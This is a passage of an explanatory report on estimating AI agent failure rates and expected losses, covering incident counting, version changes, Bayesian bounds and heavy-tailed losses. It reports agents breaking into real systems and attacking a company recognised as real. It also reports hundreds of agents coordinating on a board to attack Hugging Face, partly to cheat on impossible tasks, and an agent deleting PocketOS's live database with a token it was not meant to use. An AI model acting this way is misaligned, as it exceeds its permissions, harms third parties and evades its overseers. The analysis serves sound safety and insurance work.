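AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing platform GitHub with instructions for using accounts and files it had created there, and agents in later runs found and used them. Treating the 10 runs as independent would give an upper limit of about 14% on the share of runs with such actions, but the true uncertainty is greater because the runs were linked.

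All 122 runs also came from one evaluation, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. They are evidence about h in an unusually hazardous setting, but give almost no information about q.

The attack on Hugging Face that same month involved far more agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them contacted each other through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

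The agents joined a common effort that they found on the board, so the figure of 700 mainly reflects how far one failure spread. It counts as a single event when estimating how often such attacks start. With one event, the 95% lower and upper limits on the expected number of such attacks are about 0.05 and 4.7, so the upper limit is more than 90 times the lower. If there had been 700 independent failures, they would have determined the failure rate to within about 7%.

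### Should Anthropic's break-ins count as seven, four or one?

Anthropic found break-ins in seven runs. Four of those runs attacked the same target, so the seven can also be counted as four incidents, or as one event, because the same partner's misconfigured environments led to all of them.

The table applies each count to the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider scan, assuming the scan missed nothing. The last column converts events back into runs, assuming future events would involve as many runs, on average, as the observed events did.

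| What counts as one event | Events observed | Upper 95% limit on the expected number of events | Upper limit on events per billion transcripts | Upper limit on break-in runs per billion transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 7 | 13.1 | 27 | 27 |
| An incident | 4 | 9.2 | 19 | 33 |
| A shared cause | 1 | 4.7 | 10 | 69 |

A shared cause can affect many runs. Allowing for this raises the upper limit on break-in runs from 27 to 69 per billion, though the higher figure is rough because another faulty environment might lead to one break-in or to hundreds. Counting fewer events lowers the limit on events from 27 to 10 per billion, but that limit doesn't account for how many runs each event can affect.

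The runs should arguably be counted separately, because they involved four different models that behaved differently. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same session. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. Each run therefore gives some information about how a model behaves once it is in a faulty environment.

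The incidents are better counted as one event when estimating how often faulty environments arise. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* identifies the partner as the testing company Irregular and also links its environments to incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Irregular had not responded to ITPro's questions when the article appeared. If the link is correct, combining the three companies' records would add transcripts and incidents, but the incidents would not have three independent causes.

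The 481 million transcripts are also the wrong measure of exposure for this question, because a partner doesn't get a new chance to misconfigure an environment each time an agent runs in it. The number of partners, or of separately built environments, would be a better measure. Suppose ten partners had built environments and one had left the internet open. The upper 95% limit on the share of partners who make this mistake would be 39%, and running the agents another 481 million times in the same environments would not lower it.

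## Does a clean record carry over to the next model and to new uses?

A zero-event bound applies to the agent that produced the record, in the deployments and tasks the record covers. By the time an analyst calculates it, the developer may have replaced the model, and customers may be using the agent for something else.

The strictest view is that the old record counts for nothing once the system or its use changes. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, past operation counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too harsh. They agree that a changed system no longer produces the same random process, and that a small change can ruin its reliability. But such cases are rare, so they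 argue that the old record is still relevant, only a little less so, although it is difficult to work out how much less.

### A new model, new permissions or new tasks

How much of a clean record still applies depends on what changed. A failure rate is the rate of dangerous situations multiplied by the probability of harm in each one, and a new model mainly changes that probability. If the bookshop upgraded its agent but kept the settings file with the wrong address, the danger would be the same, but the new model might be more or less likely to notice the mistake.

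New permissions or tools change what an agent can damage. The second bookshop's agent can only read the database, so even a million clean sessions there would provide no evidence about deletions. If the owner later lets the agent write to the database, the count of sessions in which it could have deleted something starts at zero.

New kinds of task change how often dangerous situations arise. An agent switched from answering questions about stock to clearing out old records will run delete commands far more often, even with the same model and permissions. Changes in model, tasks and permissions probably often come together, because people have reason to give a better model harder work and more access.

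### How long does one model's record get?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, followed it with Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. As an illustration, suppose a model in use for 60 days ran 13.5 million sessions a week, as many as the whole Copilot sample, and all were clean:

1. 13.5 million × 60/7 ≈ 116 million sessions
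2. 3 / 116 million ≈ 2.6 in 100 million

If its successor then took over all the work and the analyst started a new record, the limit after the first day would be 1.6 in a million, 60 times looser. Reaching a limit of 1 in 100 million takes about five months at this traffic, so a model that lasted 60 days would never get there. When several models share the traffic, each records fewer sessions. A model with a tenth of the sessions would reach a limit of 2.6 in 10 million in 60 days.

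Each new model needs a new record because successive models can behave very differently. In Anthropic's simulation of the break-in by Claude Mythos 5, that model behaved harmfully about 80% of the time, while two later models, including Claude Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. If real incidents followed the same ratio, a bound from Opus 5's record would have to be about 2.7 times higher to hold for Mythos 5. That assumption is very uncertain, and Anthropic itself is cautious about applying the simulated rates to the real world.

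Anthropic also tested its models for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. This tendency has generally declined across its released models, which suggests that a newer model will usually be safer in this respect. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the decline, but it could not find a single root cause for the behaviour in Mythos 5. Until Anthropic knows why the tendency declined, it is hard to say whether the next model will keep the improvement.

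### Adding what was known before the record began

Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure of 275 million miles without using what engineers knew about a car before it drove. Lorenzo Strigini at City, University of London, Xingyu Zhao, then at Heriot-Watt University, and their colleagues responded with a method they call conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which few people can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that only requires the assessor to state a confidence θ (theta) that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε (epsilon). This goal is stricter than p, the limit that the record is supposed to establish. Of the many priors that fit the assessor's statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence that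 the failure rate is within p.

For a clean record, this least favourable prior allows just two failure rates. With probability θ the rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. Otherwise it is just above p, so the system misses the limit by so little that testing has the greatest difficulty in exposing it. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence c that the rate is within the limit after n clean trials:

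c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) × (1 − ε)ⁿ/(1 − p)ⁿ

The left side is the odds after the test, and θ/(1 − θ) is the odds before it. For small rates, the last fraction is about e^(n(p − ε)). In the paper's main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate one hundredth of that. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the goal and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

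1. The odds before the test are 0.9/0.1 = 9.
2. The odds needed are 0.95/0.05 = 19.
3. Clean driving must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11.
4. This requires n × (p − ε) = ln 2.11 ≈ 0.747.
5. Since p − ε is 1.079 per 100 million miles, n is about 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, considerably more than theirs. The table applies the same formula to two other starting points. Its last two columns illustrate the calculation for agents, assuming a limit of 1 in 10 million sessions and a goal of 1 in a billion.

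| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Clean miles needed | Clean sessions needed | Time at Copilot's June traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52 million | 3.8 weeks |
| 50% | 273 million | 30 million | 2.2 weeks |
| 90% | 69 million | 7.5 million | 4 days |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | none |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the assessor's starting confidence. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no test, and for someone who starts at 90%, the 69 million miles raise confidence by only five percentage points. The method also can't support a limit stricter than the goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) wrote that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the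 confidence one can have before it.

The 90% needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods because it doesn't rely on machine learning. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as expected. An access control that stops an agent from deleting live data could serve the same purpose. Without something like it, a claim of 90% confidence in a new model would be hard to defend, because the history of comparable agents is so short. Agents also gain less from a strong prior than cars do, because at Copilot's traffic even a sceptic would need less than a month of clean sessions, if those sessions were independent and someone had searched them all.

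A strong prior also makes each failure add more to the mileage required. After one death, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion with conservative Bayesian inference and 90% prior confidence. Under the least favourable prior after a death, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, with one death per quadrillion miles, whereas without a death it would only just meet the goal. The death is therefore strong evidence that this car does not meet its goal.

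### When the system or its use changes

The method also applies when version B of a system replaces version A, which has a clean record. The assessor must then state a second confidence, φ (phi), that B's failure rate is no higher than A's. Suppose A has driven the 69 million clean miles from the example. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many clean miles B needs before the same claim holds for it with 95% confidence.

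| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, B needs 19 million miles. At 80%, B needs more than twice the distance that was enough for A, even with A's record counted as evidence. This is because A's assessment started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, while B's starts only from its resemblance to A. The same figures apply if the same car moves to another city.

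Beyond a certain point, more clean driving by A even lowers the confidence in B. A very long clean record suggests that A is exceptionally safe, and an exceptionally safe system is hard to match. Even if we are 80% confident in general that B is no worse than A, B could still be worse in the cases where A is this safe.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. It assumes with confidence φ that B is no worse than A, whatever A's true failure rate is. This is reasonable if B is A with an independent safety monitor added, because B should then fail only in situations where A would have failed too. Under this assumption, more clean driving by A always helps, but until B has a record of its own, the guaranteed confidence in B can't exceed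 φ, no matter how long A's record is.

Even an unlimited clean record for the old version therefore gives the new one a starting confidence of at most φ. If φ is 90%, B still needs 69 million clean miles of its own to reach 95%, just as A did. In the illustration for agents, the new version needs 7.5 million clean sessions.

Adding a permission check to an existing agent fits this assumption fairly well. A newly trained model is closer to another case Salako and colleagues describe, a replacement built to the same requirements by better methods. Such replacements are usually better, but any one of them could turn out unusually poor even if the process is good. Even a better model doesn't guarantee a safer system. Zhao and colleagues say that improving the machine-learning parts of a car probably makes human supervisors less ready to step in when they should. The same could happen to people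 who approve an agent's actions.

The most recent work in this line, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), estimates how much new testing old evidence can replace. In one example, an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 clean trials in winter replace about 120 in summer. That number depends on the assumed inputs, and additional winter trials add less and less. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

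A developer can also claim safety for only a limited amount of further use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a system can operate before the probability of an accident exceeds an accepted level. Each stretch of safe operation extends this limit, so a fleet can start small and grow in steps, though a larger fleet covers the same number of miles in fewer months. A developer could apply the same approach to a new model by first giving it to a small share of users, or by withholding the riskiest permissions until it has a record without them. But sessions without those permissions would provide little evidence about the risk of granting them.

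### Can a developer strike a failure from the record after fixing it?

Suppose the bookshop corrects the address in its settings file. The deletion can't happen again in the same way, so counting it against the agent seems to overstate the future failure rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) similarly note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that data on a fatal car accident may become obsolete if the accident leads to a redesign.

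But the clean sessions also came from the old system. An analyst who discards the failure because the system has changed, but keeps the clean sessions, is selecting evidence. The nuclear industry avoids this by discarding both. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that if the software of a reactor protection system fails during its reliability test, engineers have to correct it and restart the test from scratch. The test for the system at Sizewell B, a British power station, consisted of 5,000 simulated emergencies and supported a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

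Removing failures from the record once they are fixed can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent runs 13.5 million sessions a week and has one catastrophic failure each week, always of a new kind. The developer fixes each failure and removes it from the record. After a year, the record shows 702 million sessions and no failures, which gives an upper limit of 4.3 failures per billion sessions. The agent actually failed 52 times, a rate of 74 per billion sessions, which is 17 times that limit.

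Salako and colleagues point out that fixes also sometimes introduce new faults and occasionally make a system less reliable. They treat the repaired system as a version B, with φ limited by how often similar fixes have done harm in the past. The old record then still counts as some evidence, without assuming that the fix is certain to work.

Another approach, reliability-growth modeling, keeps all the failures and estimates how their frequency falls as developers fix faults. The 2019 paper applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's test drives to forecast how often a human driver would have to take over. The forecasts were useful for planning further tests, but the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues warns against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Failures can become rarer overall even if some updates make the car worse. If the latest version, which people are about to use, were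 much worse than the one before, the forecast wouldn't reflect that until the next failure.

Whether to remove a failure from the record depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The old failure may deserve little weight in estimating the chance that the same accident recurs, if the fix has been well tested. It should stay in the record when the analyst is estimating the chance of a failure nobody has anticipated, because it is evidence of how many dangers the developer's tests miss. Anthropic has added situations like those that led to its incidents to its pre-release tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

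Starting again from zero would be easier for agents than for cars, because a single clean week of Copilot's traffic would restore a limit of 2.2 in 10 million. But customers would be exposed to the new version's risk during that week, unless the developer could run enough realistic sessions in a test environment.

Giving an earlier record partial credit requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They find that a record that doesn't distinguish between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An agent's log would need to include at least the model version, permissions, task type and failure type.

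### Reweighting old tasks to match a new mix

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the old sessions are still valid trials, but in the wrong proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to correct for this. The analyst divides the work into classes and, for each one, compares its share of future work, pᵢ, with the number of clean trials in the record, nᵢ. The upper 95% limit for the new mix is then approximately

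3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

The largest ratio belongs to the class with the least evidence relative to its future use. A clean record allows the most future failures when they all occur in that class, so that class alone determines the limit. If the old and new mixes are the same, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/n for every class, and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

In one example, a test has 3,000 clean trials in five classes, with only 6 in the smallest class. If the mix of classes stays the same, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the smallest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of the mix, the limit rises 51-fold to 5.1% under the approximate formula, or 40-fold to 4.0% under the exact calculation. Another 300 clean trials in that class would bring the limit back to about 0.1%. Even with those trials, the limit could be 2.3 times the original if a different class gained the ten percentage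 points instead. Guaranteeing the original limit whenever no class gains more than ten points would take 300 extra clean trials in every class, or 1,500 in total, half the size of the original test.

The same thing could happen to a much larger record. Suppose that 13,500 of 13.5 million clean agent sessions, or 0.1%, involved a live database, and that this share then rises to 10%. The limit becomes 3 × 0.1/13,500, or about 22 in a million, 100 times looser than before. Restoring the original limit would take about 1.3 million more clean database sessions, because the other 13.49 million sessions can't substitute for them.

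Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of tasks, but it assumes that the failure rate within each class stays the same. A new model can change the rate in every class at once, and new permissions can make a familiar task more dangerous. The classes also have to be narrow enough. If "database work" used to mean small queries and now means moving whole databases, the old sessions in that class are poor evidence for the new ones. Microsoft's usage records leave out prompts and commands, so they lack the detail needed to sort sessions into classes for most kinds of work.

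If a kind of task never occurred in the record, nᵢ is zero and the formula does not apply. The record is compatible with any failure rate on that kind of task, including 100%. If 0.1% of an agent's future sessions transferred money and none of its past sessions did, the record could not rule out that every transfer would fail. The limit for the new mix would be at least 1 in 1,000, about 4,500 times the original limit, and more sessions without transfers would not lower it.

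## How can a few events dominate the expected loss?

In a zero-event bound, a failure that costs $10,000 and one that costs $1 billion each count as one failure. An insurer, or a company deciding whether to use an agent, also needs to know how much failures cost. The usual measure is the expected loss, the failure rate multiplied by the average loss per failure.

The ideal bound from 13.5 million clean sessions limits the failure rate to 2.2 in 10 million. But a clean record contains no losses, so it gives no information about how large they would be. Without an assumption about that, the only safe figure for the average loss is the largest possible loss:

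- If the largest possible loss is $10 million, the expected loss is at most about $2.20 per session.
- If it is $1 billion, the expected loss is at most about $220 per session.

For the next week of the same traffic, these limits amount to $30 million and $3 billion, which in each case is three failures at the maximum loss. The record would look the same in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. If nobody can name a maximum loss, the expected loss has no upper limit.

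Both figures assume that every failure costs the maximum, which is very pessimistic. If the average failure cost $50,000, the limit would be about one cent per session. A realistic limit therefore depends on the distribution of loss sizes.

### Power laws and the tail index

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are common enough to make up much of the total. The simplest model of such a tail is a power law, also known as a Pareto distribution. If u is the smallest loss that counts, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

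(u/x)ᵃ

where a is the tail index. With an index of 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. With an index of 1, they are only ten times as rare. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the average loss as u × a/(a − 1), provided that a is above 1.

The share of the total loss that comes from the largest fraction f of events follows in four steps:

1. The largest fraction f consists of the losses above some size x, where (u/x)ᵃ = f. Solving for x gives x = u × f^(−1/a).
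2. Losses above x follow the same power law, but start at x instead of u. Their average is therefore x × a/(a − 1).
3. Their share of the total is f times their average, divided by the average of all losses. This simplifies to f × x/u.
4. Substituting the value of x gives f × f^(−1/a), or f^(1 − 1/a).

The table illustrates the result for failures that cost at least $10,000.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Share of the total from the largest 1% | Share from the largest 0.1% |
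|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12,600 | $15,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | $14,100 | $20,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | $15,900 | $30,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $18,800 | $110,000 | 66% | 53% |

When the index falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median loss rises by less than a fifth, while the average nearly quadruples. Someone who has seen only a few typical failures would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

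At an index of 1.1, one failure in 200 costs more than about $1.24 million. These failures account for 62% of the expected loss, since 0.005^(1 − 1/1.1) is about 0.62. A record of 200 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and in that case its average loss would typically be about $42,000, well under half of the true expected loss of $110,000.

A few records overestimate the expected loss instead. A single loss of $100 million among 200 failures would add $500,000 to the average. Over many records, these large overestimates balance the more common underestimates, but an analyst usually has only one record.

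The chance of an underestimate depends on the tail index. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) notes that sums of many independent random quantities can converge to only one family of distributions, the stable distributions. For power-law losses with a tail index *a* between 1 and 2, the shape of the stable distribution implies that the average of a long record falls below the true mean with a probability of about 1/*a*, which is 67% at an index of 1.5 and 91% at 1.1.

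At an index of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. If losses are grouped into bands, such as $10,000 to $100,000 and $100,000 to $1 million, those in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below but 10ᵃ times as rare, where a is the index. Each band therefore contributes 10^(1 − a) times as much to the expected loss as the band below. At an index of 1.1, each band contributes 79% as much as the one below, and the sum stays finite. At 1, every band contributes the same amount, and at 0.7 each contributes twice as much as the one below, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. The average loss in any real record is still finite, but it tends to keep rising as more failures occur.

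### What tail index do comparable losses have?

No public dataset of losses caused by AI agents seems large enough to estimate a tail index. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for agents, uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents as evidence of how severe losses might be, but not as direct evidence of how often agents would cause insurance claims.

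In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that an index of incidents with advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the period, though they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They also think the largest losses are growing. Their examples range from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false claims by Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither case involved an agent deleting data.

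Trout and colleagues warn that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed, but this is a forecast rather than a measurement, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI. If incidents do become rarer and losses more heavy-tailed, agents wouldn't necessarily become cheaper to insure. For example, an 80% fall in frequency and a fivefold rise in the average loss would leave the expected loss unchanged.

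The closest measured analogues to losses from AI agents come from cyber incidents and banks. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008) analysed thefts of personal records. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to study cyber incidents that affected more than one organisation. Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) analysed banks' operational losses, which result from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. His tail indices in the table come from Chen and Wang, who also cite two later studies of cyber losses.

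| Type of loss | Data | Size measured in | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of personal records (Maillart and Sornette) | 956 incidents, mainly in the US, 2000–2008 | Records | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Cyber incidents with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | More than 150 incidents, 2020–2024 | Victims | 0.74 |
| Cyber losses (two studies cited by Chen and Wang) | Published in 2019 and 2020 | Losses | 0.6–0.7 |
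| Operational losses at banks (Moscadelli) | More than 47,000 losses at 89 banks, from a survey launched in 2002 | Money | 0.7–1.2, depending on the line of business |

Most of these indices are below 1. For thefts of personal records, the power law fitted incidents above about 70,000 records. The index stayed the same while the number of incidents rose steeply until 2006, and it was similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an index of 0.7, the total loss grows roughly as the number of events to the power of 1.4, so doubling the number of events multiplies the total by about 2.7.

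This undermines the usual reasoning behind insurance, which is that diversification makes losses more predictable. An insurer that doubles its number of policies also doubles its premiums, but at an index of 0.7 its losses would typically more than double. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, discuss the same difficulty for banks, where managers also rely on diversification.

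These indices may not apply to money lost through agents, because two of the datasets count records or victims instead of dollars. If the cost of a theft grew only with the square root of the number of records, an index of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, and the mean would be finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record does fall in larger breaches.

They also could not rule out two other distributions with finite means, a lognormal and a power law that drops off faster at very large sizes. Both fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, and used it to estimate that an incident 100 times larger than the largest in their data would occur about every 206 years. They estimated that it would cost $200 billion, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the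 number of victims. When they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of their data, the estimated time between such incidents had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the original estimate.

Estimating a tail index requires data on many large losses. One common method averages the logarithms of x/u over the losses x above a threshold u, then takes the reciprocal of that average as the index a. With k such losses, the standard error is about a/√k. Estimating an index of 1.1 to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would therefore require about 460 losses above the threshold. Analysts often use only the largest 5% of a dataset, so they would need more than 9,000 losses in total. Even in the bank data, six of the eight lines of business had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below it. A developer with data on seven agent failures couldn't tell whether the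 average loss was finite.

### Does it help that every loss is finite?

One objection to an infinite mean is that losses have an upper limit, which makes the mean finite. No loss can exceed all the money in the world, and Taleb and Cirillo (2015) add in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a firm can't lose more than it is worth.

The mean then depends on the upper limit, which we can rarely determine from the data. Losses near the limit almost never occur, and below it a capped distribution looks nearly the same as an uncapped one. The table shows the average loss for failures that cost at least $10,000, counting any loss above the maximum as equal to the maximum.

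| Tail index | Maximum $10 million | Maximum $1 billion | Maximum $100 billion | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $29,400 | $29,900 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1.1 | $59,900 | $78,400 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| 0.7 | $241,000 | $1.0 million | $4.2 million | Infinite |

At an index of 1.5, the objection is correct because the maximum hardly affects the average. At 0.7, each hundredfold increase in the maximum raises the average about fourfold. Multiplying the averages in the last row by the ideal bound of 2.2 in 10 million gives 5 cents, 23 cents and 93 cents per session for the three maximums. These are much lower than the limits of $2.20 and $220 at the start, because most failures cost far less than the maximum. But the lower figures hold only if agent losses follow this power law, which a clean record cannot confirm.

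The average loss also depends on how the analyst imposes the maximum. Taleb and Cirillo describe three methods. For an index of 0.7 and a maximum of $10 million, cutting off the tail and spreading its probability over smaller losses gives an average of $163,000. Counting larger losses as exactly $10 million gives $241,000, as in the table. Their own method, which compresses the tail smoothly towards the maximum, gives about $214,000. Chen and Wang similarly warn that bounding a distribution or giving it a lighter tail can produce varying or even misleading results.

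The right maximum depends on whose losses are counted. A company's value limits what its owners can lose but not the harm to everyone else. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. Even past losses can be hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, at "some tens of billions" of dollars, while the catalogue that Henderson and colleagues use lists the same event at $1.7 billion.

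### How the setting decided the damage at PocketOS

The same action can cause very different losses in different deployments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

The company's founder described the accident in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file, though PocketOS had created that token for managing web addresses. The volume contained the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so a single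 call deleted the data and the backups in nine seconds.

The most recent other backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab writes in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also kept off-site copies for disasters. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent had used the API, where deletion was immediate.

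The damage therefore depended on details that had little to do with the agent. A deletion made through the website would have been easy to reverse. If Railway had been unable to recover the data, PocketOS would have had only a three-month-old copy and whatever it could rebuild. An analyst who recorded the loss 30 hours after the accident would have rated it far more severe than one who waited for the recovery. Insurers have a similar problem with open claims, which often contain only estimates or placeholder amounts.

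Maillart and Sornette found that the largest thefts in their data on breaches grew with an organisation's number of employees to the power of about 1.3, so an organisation with ten times as many employees could lose about 20 times as many records. They inferred that once an attacker is inside, taking many records isn't much harder than taking a few. Similarly, deleting many records may not be much harder than deleting a few for an agent with access to a whole database, since one command can delete all of it.

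### Separate bounds for small and large losses

Dividing failures into severity classes separates common small losses from rare large ones. Suppose a complete search of 13.5 million independent sessions found 40 failures that cost between $10,000 and $100,000, four that cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and none that cost more, and that the largest possible loss is $1 billion. The table uses the maximum loss in each class for every failure, to give a cautious limit.

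| Loss per failure | Failures found | Upper 95% limit on the expected number | Upper limit on the expected loss | Per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 40 | 52.1 | $5.2 million | $0.39 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 4 | 9.2 | $9.2 million | $0.68 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 0 | 3.0 | $30 million | $2.20 |
| $10 million to $1 billion | 0 | 3.0 | $3 billion | $220 |

The class above $10 million accounts for almost 99% of the total limit, although it contains no failures. Data can determine the cost of smaller failures fairly well, but the limit for the largest class depends almost entirely on the assumed maximum. More sessions would lower the per-session limit for every class, but the largest class would still dominate as long as it stayed empty and the assumed maximum stayed the same.

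To guarantee 95% confidence for all four limits together, the analyst would calculate each at 98.75%, which raises the limit for an empty class from 3.0 failures to 4.4. If every class were empty, adding three failures for each would be too pessimistic, because the limit of three applies to all failures together. In the worst case, all three fall in the largest class.

A session is evidence about a class of losses only if it could have produced a loss of that size. If a loss above $10 million was possible in one session in 1,000, the upper limit on its rate in those sessions is 2.2 in 10,000. A customer whose agent can't cause more than $1 million in damage can leave out the two largest classes.

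### Lowering the bound by capping the loss

A developer or customer can reduce the largest possible loss without collecting more data. For each cap on losses, the next table shows how much clean traffic would give the same limit on expected loss if losses of $1 billion remained possible. Each cap is applied to the same clean record of 13.5 million sessions.

| Largest possible loss | Upper limit on the expected loss per session | Clean sessions needed for the same limit without the cap | Time at Copilot's June traffic |
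|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $220 | 13.5 million | 1 week |
| $10 million | $2.20 | 1.35 billion | 1.9 years |
| $100,000 | 2.2 cents | 135 billion | 192 years |

Lowering the limit on losses may reduce the actual expected loss by a much smaller proportion. In the power-law example with an index of 0.7, lowering the limit from $1 billion to $10 million reduces the average loss by about three quarters. At an index of 1.5, it reduces the average by less than 2%, because large losses contributed little to it. Lowering the limit is most useful when the tail is heavy, which is also when past losses are the least reliable guide to the average.

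Backups can limit the loss from a deletion to the work of restoring the data and redoing whatever was done since the last copy. Delays give people time to reverse a mistake. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and to the backups themselves. A delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but an agent that corrupts a few records might go unnoticed for weeks. Spending limits can cap the loss from bad payments or excessive use of paid services, though they don't protect data.

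A cap can also fail. Let r be the upper limit on the failure rate, C the capped loss and M the loss that is possible without the cap. If q is the probability that the cap fails when the agent does, the expected loss per session is at most

r × (C + q × M)

Suppose backups normally cap the loss at $100,000, the loss without them could reach $1 billion, and q, the probability that the backups fail, is one in 1,000. The bracket is then $100,000 + $1 million, and the limit on expected loss is about 24 cents per session instead of 2.2 cents. Most of that expected loss comes from the rare cases in which the backups fail.

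Testers can estimate q by restoring data from backups. By the rule of three, about 3,000 restorations without a failure are needed to show that q is at most one in 1,000. The tests also have to resemble the accident. If a single call can delete both the data and its only backup, q is 1 for that accident, even if every test of the backup succeeded. Storing the backup with another provider, under a password the agent can't reach, makes losing both together much less likely.

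The frequency bound from the old record also stops applying if customers give the agent riskier work because they trust the backups.

A spending limit on each session doesn't necessarily limit the total loss from one event, because many sessions can fail together. If a faulty update led 100,000 sessions to waste $1,000 each, the total loss would be $100 million, even if every session had a $1,000 limit and stayed within it. A limit on the whole account would protect one customer, but an insurer with many customers could still face claims from all of them at once. Trout and colleagues consider this a serious risk for agents because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

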